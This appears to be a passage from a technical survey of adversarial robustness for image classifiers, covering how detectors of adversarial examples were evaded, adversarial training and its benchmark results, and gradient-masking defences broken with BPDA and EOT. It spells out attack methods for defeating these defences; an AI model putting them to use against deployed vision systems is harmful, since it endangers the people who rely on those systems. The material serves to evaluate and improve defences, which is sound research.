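In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman's. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector was trained but does not have it, so they train a copy on other data, attack the copy, and hope the attack also works on the original.

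Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack for all three. They changed its objective when the attacker knew the detector, so that the image also had to pass as natural. In the table, distortion is the average L2 length of the perturbation, which was 2.05 on the undefended MNIST network.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacked images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant 40% false alarms | Always succeeded; distortion 2.26 on MNIST |
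| Separate detector network | Caught 98% on MNIST; failed on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; distortion 2.31 on MNIST |
| Detector network reading inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; distortion up from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded |
| Classifier restricted to the main principal components | No separate test | Easier to attack than an ordinary network |
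| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Had already failed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy test on batches | Missed the attack on both datasets | Had already failed |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded; distortion 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
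| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded with no extra distortion |

Detectors that were neural networks did worst, because an attacker can fool two networks in much the same way as one. Metzen and colleagues had foreseen this. They tested an attack that raised the classifier's loss while making the detector less likely to flag the input, and they trained a hardened detector against it. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector only on fixed attacks, so their result applies to the basic version. The basic version had caught 99% of simple attacks, but it struggled with Carlini and Wagner's even when they made no attempt to evade it.

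Some apparent signs of attack turned out to be artefacts of the dataset. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that the last patterns have unusual weights in attacked images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the images' borders. MNIST digits are surrounded by a border that is almost always blank, so the last patterns consist largely of border pixels, which the attack had slightly brightened. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame, they found no such difference between attacked and ordinary images.

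Kernel density also failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example and found that the attacked image had the higher density score 80% of the time, meaning it looked more typical of its assigned class than the original did of its own. Feinman and colleagues had reported that density fell in 92.4% of cases under a Carlini–Wagner attack, but they used a version that changes few pixels by large amounts. Its changes had an average L2 length of 2.70, many times what the L2 version needs. The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement, although the networks differed too.

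On MNIST the density score did detect the unaware attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their objective:

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

Here x′ is the altered image and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty disappears only when the altered image has a higher density than half of the training set. The attack first made an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until it met this condition. This raised the distortion to 3.81, at which a person might begin to notice something wrong. The attack needed only 100 randomly chosen training images to estimate the density, and it worked equally well for an attacker who had 5% of the training data and none of the data the defender used.

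### How the dropout detector failed

The dropout score performed better. At a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, it caught 96% of examples from two older attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. Even against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated the detector as one more class. To the logits Z of the ten real classes they added an eleventh,

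(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

which beats all the others exactly when the uncertainty is above the threshold τ. An image that this combined network assigns to the target class must therefore have fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The approach had worked against the detector networks, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples.

Suitable adversarial examples existed, but the attack had failed because its objective was hard to optimise. U(x) depends on probabilities, while the rest of the objective uses logits, so no single constant c could balance the terms throughout the search. Cross-entropy had caused the same problem in earlier attacks.

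The second attack left U(x) out altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew K random dropout patterns and held them fixed, which gave K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K. They then solved

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Zⱼ(x′))

where ℓ is their usual logit loss, which is low when a network prefers the target class. If enough of the sampled networks choose the target, networks with fresh dropout patterns will probably choose it too. The passes then agree and the uncertainty is low, as in the example where the score fell to zero. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

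The detector would have appeared to catch 60% of adaptive attacks if testing had stopped after the first attempt. The second attack used no extra knowledge and differed only in its objective, so a detection rate under an "adaptive attack" may reflect a poorly designed attack as much as a strong defence.

Dropout did force the attacker to distort images more. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. More distortion is needed because the attacker does not know which units will be off, so the perturbation has to work on networks the attacker has not seen. This is much like making an example that transfers, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion. Because the perturbation already has to work on unseen networks, keeping the network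 secret adds little protection. On MNIST, examples made for one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence in their study that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The result looks better when compared with later standards, because the average attack on CIFAR-10 needed an L2 distortion of 1.1, more than twice the budget of 0.5 that became standard for that dataset. But the 1.1 figure comes from one particular attack, and a better one might need less. Carlini and Wagner also required a specific wrong label each time, which is harder than causing any error. The detector failed on CIFAR-10 if the aim is to protect against changes that people cannot see.

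He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, fooled three independently proposed detectors at once with hardly more distortion than the strongest one required alone. They also studied feature squeezing, which, like the dropout score, relies on disagreement between predictions. It classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the probabilities differ too much. On CIFAR-10, reducing the colours raised the average distortion an attack needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which is still too little to see, while smoothing did not raise it at all. Combining the two was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

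### Tests on whole batches

Grosse and colleagues had proposed a different use of statistics, which asks whether a whole batch of inputs looks ordinary. Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a trusted set of inputs x and a suspect set y:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The discrepancy is large when inputs resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set. The test shuffles the two sets together many times and recomputes the discrepancy each time to judge whether the original value is too large to be due to chance. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 attacked inputs were usually enough for reliable detection, though the test could not identify which inputs in a mixed batch had been tampered with.

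The test failed to detect the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. It missed batches of 100 attacked digits, and on CIFAR-10 it missed the attack even with all 10,000 images in the test set. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the test's failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to the way earlier researchers had used the test. They had compared raw pixels, using a kernel that was not tuned to find the relevant differences. Their shuffling also assumed that the images were independent, but an attacker may make several from one photograph. Gao and colleagues instead compared activations from a late layer of the classifier, tuned the kernel and corrected for dependence.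 Their modified test detected attacked batches. When they tried to fool the classifier and the test together, the share of images that fooled the classifier fell from 100% to 61%, and the test still detected the batches.

But batch tests can be fooled too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, altered images so that tests which had correctly distinguished a set of cats from a set of dogs no longer did so. Combining several tests almost always failed against an attack aimed at all of them, although training the kernel on attacked sets helped considerably.

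Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) bring uncertainty back in the newest version, *USAD*, which measures how widely a batch's late-layer activations spread and how they vary when random noise is added to each image. They set the test to raise false alarms on about 5% of clean batches and attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 4/255. Gao's test detected 29% of attacked batches of ten, while the new one detected all of them. An attacker who knew the new test reduced its detection rate to 82% for batches of ten, but only to 99.8% for batches of twenty. When the attacker targeted a test that used spread alone, the detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 19%.

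These results are much better than those of 2017, but they are for batches of images, and a clinic would need to know whether a single scan had been attacked. Attacks are also harder to detect when the attacker's images are mixed with those of ordinary users. When only ten images in a batch of fifty were attacked, Zhou's combined test raised an alarm 35% of the time, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it. The test can also raise an alarm over harmless changes in the data. A batch test therefore seems more useful as a monitor that triggers other defences. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) use one in roughly this way, sending inputs that pass the test straight to the classifier and cleaning the rest with a denoiser first. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy against adaptive white-box attacks.

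### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with advice on evaluation. They thought most of it obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of it. They advised researchers to begin with a strong iterative attack, because detectors that catch the fast gradient sign method often miss stronger attacks. The next step was to attack the classifier and detector together, using an objective that gradient descent can minimise and that is low only when the image fools both. They also advised testing on more than MNIST, because its blank borders had shown that results on it alone are not enough.

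Evaluations of detectors should also report false alarms alongside detections. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, the detector that caught 81% of attacks with a 28% false-alarm rate would catch 81 of them and reject almost 28,000 ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner suggested reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Their last recommendation was to publish the code. They could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even after writing to the authors, and had to rebuild those detectors before attacking them.

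## Training on attacked inputs, from 2017

In adversarial training, the classifier itself learns from attacked inputs, whereas the detectors of 2017 left it unchanged and tried to recognise attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2014 with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues used a much stronger attack in 2017, and today's most robust image classifiers still rely on their method.

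### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has done their worst:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the loss on an input is small even at the true maximum, no attack within the perturbation budget can fool the network on that input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

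Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ budget the algorithm is:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
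5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. If a colour value is 100 out of 255 and the random start puts it at 103, three upward steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to the limit of 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes back down. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it cannot make such corrections.

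Training then treats the attacked picture as an ordinary training picture and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so this adjustment might not lower the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth functions if the attack has found the true maximum. Real networks do not quite meet these conditions, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

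### Why the inner attack has to be strong

A weak attack underestimates the maximum loss, so a network can achieve a low training loss without becoming robust. This happened when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on inputs attacked with the fast gradient sign method and a large budget. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, and the networks overfitted to them. They classified unaltered pictures poorly and had no resistance to PGD. One-step training worked better with small budgets, because the loss is then close to linear over the permitted region and the two attacks find similar perturbations.

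PGD could also underestimate the maximum loss by getting stuck at a much lower local maximum. To check, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. The experiment cannot rule out a few perturbations with much higher losses that gradient-based attacks would miss.

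Robustness also takes a larger network, because the decision boundary has to go around the whole box of permitted perturbations around each training picture instead of only separating the pictures themselves. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training assigned every input to the same class when trained against PGD.

The CIFAR-10 network, ten times wider than the standard design, classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts.

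*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant used in many of the strongest later networks. It divides the robust error into inputs that the network gets wrong anyway and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The training loss has a term for each, L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)). The second term penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the attacked picture. It does not involve the true label, so it can also use unlabelled pictures. The number β sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks, raising β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.4% robust accuracy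 against 1,000 steps of PGD.

### Results under stronger attacks

Among defences without a mathematical guarantee, only adversarial training has held up for years. Its published figures were usually somewhat too high, but stronger attacks lowered them by a few points, not to zero. The best evidence comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which tested 49 defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one network, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0% and the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%. Another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one with a reported 31.4% fell to zero.

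Adversarial training does not guarantee a reliable robustness figure, because the result depends on the training settings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that even TRADES can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. A developer who trains a new network this way still has to test it with attacks.

### The leaderboard in 2026

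RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. This matters for the current record because people cite two figures for it.

*MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), reports the higher figure, 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Their method freezes an adversarially trained network and inserts an operation before each activation function. The operation replaces any internal value close to its average over the training set with that average. This removes small variations that carry little useful information but that an attacker can exploit. The operation also blocks the gradient wherever it acts, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients.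 They argued that the improvement was real because it also appeared under a gradient-free attack, and because their own adaptive attack removed only a little of it.

A later attack replaced the blocked gradient with an approximate one and lowered the figure to 73.10%. The network to which Amini and colleagues had added their operation scored 73.71% without it, so this test gives no evidence of a gain. That original network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives it the same rank.

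| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy at about 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 73.1% |

The table gives the AutoAttack result for the first two networks. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in seven years, and clean accuracy rose too, but the record has not improved since 2024. The best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked pictures, on a dataset with only ten classes. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. Before the MeanSparse add-on, the leading networks scored 59.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at 8/255.

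### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with one another, which hides how much accuracy a buyer would give up. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The networks fall into four tracks: 98 for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. Bunzel took each network's clean accuracy and subtracted the accuracy of an ordinarily trained reference. The choice of reference changes the answer a great deal, as these average differences in percentage points show:

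| Track | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Exact same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best ordinary models often have newer designs than the robust networks, and some had far more training data, so comparing the two measures several differences at once. It may still be the right comparison for a buyer, who could use the best ordinary model instead. On ImageNet, the ordinary models' clean accuracy ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%. The most robust ImageNet network in the study reaches 78.8%, which is 12.2 points below the best ordinary model but only 3.8 below the median.

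Comparing networks of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. But some architectures have no published accuracy for ordinary training, so Bunzel had to use a related architecture in 94 of 184 cases, including many of the best CIFAR networks. The accuracies also come from different laboratories with different training recipes, so a difference of a percentage point or two means little.

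The averages include old networks, and the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than the best ordinary model. The leading robust network still gets about 630 of 10,000 wrong, compared with about 50 for the best ordinary model. If attacks are rare, these extra mistakes could outnumber the ones that robustness prevents.

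Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragile features contain real information about the class. If they are right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it discourages a network from using those features and the remaining ones may not be enough to classify every picture.

### How far more data and computing power can go

Much of the recent progress came from training larger networks on synthetic pictures made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For pictures as good as real ones, the main formula is

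L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and A, B, a, b and E constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it had used. A network with less than a third as many weights beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. With more computation, the researchers reached their record of 73.7%.

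The long-range forecast is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. An extrapolation this long, based on one family of networks and one dataset, could easily be wrong about the exact ceiling. It is better evidence that simply enlarging the current method is impractical. The formulas do not cover more efficient methods, which might do better.

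One reason for a ceiling is that some attacked pictures also fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. On average, the three classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and all of them did clearly better on the originals. If they had also classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

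The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the people's estimated accuracy to 96.5%.

The study had only three participants, all from the research team, and they saw the originals only after the attacked versions, so practice may have widened the difference. Still, it casts doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. For these tiny pictures and this network, the assumption failed about 7% of the time. It probably fails less often when the target is an ordinary network. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which attacks fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. That makes sense if a robust network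 relies more on visible features, because an attacker then has to change something visible.

The finding also affects how to judge an uncertainty estimate. The benchmark counts a network's confident answer of "deer" as an error even if the attack has changed the picture so much that a person reviewing it would also see a deer.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist a particular kind of perturbation up to a particular size, and protection fades quickly beyond that size. Before adding their own operation, Amini and colleagues trained a modest CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of up to 8/255, then attacked it with larger ones. Its accuracy fell from 49.1% at 8/255 to 28.1% at 12/255 and 12.0% at 16/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

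Training against attacks measured by one distance also gives some protection against attacks measured by another. The same network, trained only against L∞ attacks, was 60.0% accurate under an L2 attack with the standard budget of 0.5. In Croce and Hein's tests, five networks trained for that budget scored between 66% and 73%, although they differed in other ways too.

The results are much worse when the attacker can choose from many kinds of change. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested sixteen defended networks against nine types of attack at twenty strengths. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing, even though average results across attacks had been improving. Dai and colleagues later trained networks on new attacks as they appeared while trying to preserve resistance to old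 ones. This helps against attacks the defender has already seen but doesn't guarantee resistance to the next one. A robust accuracy of 73.7% therefore applies to only one budget, and a deployer has no reason to expect it to hold for a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

### Effects on confidence and calibration

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's confidence. Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean data. Other design choices, such as the activation function, also strongly influenced confidence.

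Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high to begin with, and calibration on clean inputs can conflict with calibration on attacked ones. The factory example from the first section shows this exactly. There, the sum S of the readings averaged +200 for sound parts and −200 for cracked ones, and the correct log-odds that a part was sound were 0.04 × S. Now suppose that an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.01. The worst attack moves S by 100 towards the wrong label, so the averages become +100 and −100. The model that solves the min-max problem gives the correct log-odds for these attacked readings, which are 0.02 × S. Both models call a part sound whenever S is positive, so their accuracy is always the same and only their confidence differs:

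| Inputs | Accuracy of both models | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.7% | 97.7% | 94.0% |
| Attacked by up to 0.01 | 84.1% | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| Attacked by up to 0.04 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 94.0% |

The ordinary model is calibrated on clean readings but overconfident under attack. Adversarial training produces a model that is calibrated under the attack it was trained for, but underconfident on clean readings. Temperature scaling cannot calibrate one model for both conditions, because doubling the adversarially trained model's log-odds turns it into the ordinary model. When the attacker exceeds the budget used in training (last row), the adversarially trained model is almost always wrong, with an average confidence of 94%.

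Real networks are more complicated, but some of the same effects occur. TRADES penalises any difference between the outputs for a picture and its attacked version, so low confidence on attacked pictures tends to lower confidence on the originals as well. Bartoldson and colleagues also used label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the true class with 91% in a ten-class task. Their network had a clean accuracy of 93.7%, so matching those targets exactly would make it underconfident. Part of the lower confidence of robust networks may therefore come from training choices such as label smoothing rather than from the attacked pictures. Hekler and colleagues found that many recent image models are already underconfident on ordinary data, so reducing their confidence further could make their calibration worse.

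Calibration is harder to achieve under attack. AutoAttack at the full budget lowers the record network's accuracy by 20 points, so the network's average confidence would have to fall by the same amount to match. The standard training loss does not ensure this for an attack that is also designed to keep confidence high. A deployer who wants to use a robust network's confidence should measure its calibration separately on clean and attacked inputs, and consider both when choosing any temperature.

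## Defences that hid their gradients, and how testing changed, from 2018

By 2018, iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) had become the usual test for a new defence. Several defences that required much less computation than adversarial training appeared to pass it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of these defences were still vulnerable to adversarial examples and had only made the gradient useless for finding them.

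This is gradient masking. It was also the problem with defensive distillation, where it was an accident of training. Athalye and colleagues focused on defences whose design guarantees masking, and they described three forms of it.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

A gradient is *shattered* when it doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because the defence contains a step whose output jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, one per level, and sets a digit to 1 if the value exceeds that level. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But every value between 0.6 and 0.7 has the same code, so a tiny change within that range has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still move a value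 from 0.68 to 0.71 and flip the seventh digit.

*Stochastic* gradients come from defences that use fresh random numbers for each input. One defence for ImageNet enlarges each picture to a random size and then pads it randomly with blank borders. A gradient computed for one size and position may point the wrong way for another.

*Exploding or vanishing* gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before it classifies the input. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model, which estimates how probable a picture is, to replace each input with the most probable picture it can find within the perturbation budget. It relies on the same idea as the density detectors of 2017, that attacked pictures should lie where ordinary pictures are rare. Moving them back towards ordinary pictures should then undo the attack. Computing a gradient through the whole search means multiplying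 many factors together, and the product tends to shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

### How to get the gradient back

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the input with the chain rule. BPDA changes only the backward pass:

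1. Find a smooth function that behaves roughly like the troublesome part of the defence. For thermometer encoding, a ramp can stand in for each digit's jump.
2. Run the input forward through the real defence, jumps included.
3. On the way back, use the slope of the smooth function where the real one has no useful slope.
4. Adjust the input within the budget and repeat.

Many defences clean the picture with some function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaned picture should look much like the original, so the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that g does nothing at all:

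∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the picture, works out which way to push the cleaned version, and pushes the original that way. Each step is slightly off, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes is simpler, but it worked far less well against thermometer encoding and not at all against PixelDefend.

BPDA also works against PixelDefend's long chain of computations, since the attacker can skip the chain on the backward pass. The attacker can instead search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the defence's cleaning step doesn't change the resulting picture.

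Random defences call for expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over the defence's own randomness:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker draws k new random transformations, computes a gradient for each, and moves the input along the average gradient. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is +1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

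### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the defences in nine papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences were meant to resist or detect white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof that it worked. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

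BPDA reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 50% to zero at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The likely reason is that the encoded network was trained against a weak attack, so its training did not include the perturbations it needed to resist.

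Accuracy under attack with random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to zero on ImageNet. The researchers who proposed this defence had tested it against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and had dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, and a related method that drops random pixels and fills them in had kept accuracy above 60%, but it also fell to zero for both. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

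Two of the other results are more directly relevant to uncertainty. Stochastic activation pruning switches off units at random while the network is in use, much as Monte Carlo dropout does, and its authors had tested it only with a one-step attack. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws reduced its accuracy to zero. The second result concerns a detector that measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker had ignored it, although its authors said they had never meant it as a defence.

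Defense-GAN was the one defence that was only partly broken. It works like PixelDefend, but replaces each input with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures of MNIST digits, so a perfect version of the defence would have passed them on unchanged. This counts against the hope that attacked images must lie outside the distribution of ordinary ones, at least when a generator stands in for that distribution. The actual defence did better because its search for the closest picture was slightly inaccurate, which spoiled many of the attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time.

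The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

### Five warning signs, and a defence that shows none of them

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
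- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate.

Each is a sign that the gradient attack is performing worse than it could. One of them appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples from a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

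Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights, learns during adversarial training how much to add, and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network scored 50.9% against PGD without the noise and 60.6% with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, which showed that the noise had made the network less robust.

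They recommended adding EOT to the checklist but cautioned that even this might not catch everything. Bayesian neural networks also have random weights, so any claim that they are robust must be tested with EOT too.

### Why the designers' own adaptive attacks failed

Hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had made the results trustworthy. They chose thirteen varied defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. The defences' designers had used adaptive attacks, but had carried them out badly in several different ways.

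Some evaluations stopped their attacks too early. One defence trains an ensemble whose members disagree as much as possible about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% against ten-step attacks with a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. Because these networks were trained specifically to disagree, the result is discouraging for the idea of using disagreement between networks to detect attacks.

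Other evaluations used attacks that averaged the wrong quantity. Mixup inference blends each input with randomly chosen pictures and averages the predictions. Its designers tested it by computing several perturbations separately and averaging them, but if the individual perturbations fail, their average usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step of the attack. Accuracy under attack fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network with no defence.

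A subtler mistake is to design an attack that maximises a quantity that does not measure its success. One defence uses an adversarially trained detector for each class and accepts an answer only if the detector for that class agrees. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to be robust. Its designers' attack wasted much of the perturbation budget by raising the scores of all the wrong detectors together, when it needed to fool only one. Targeting one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

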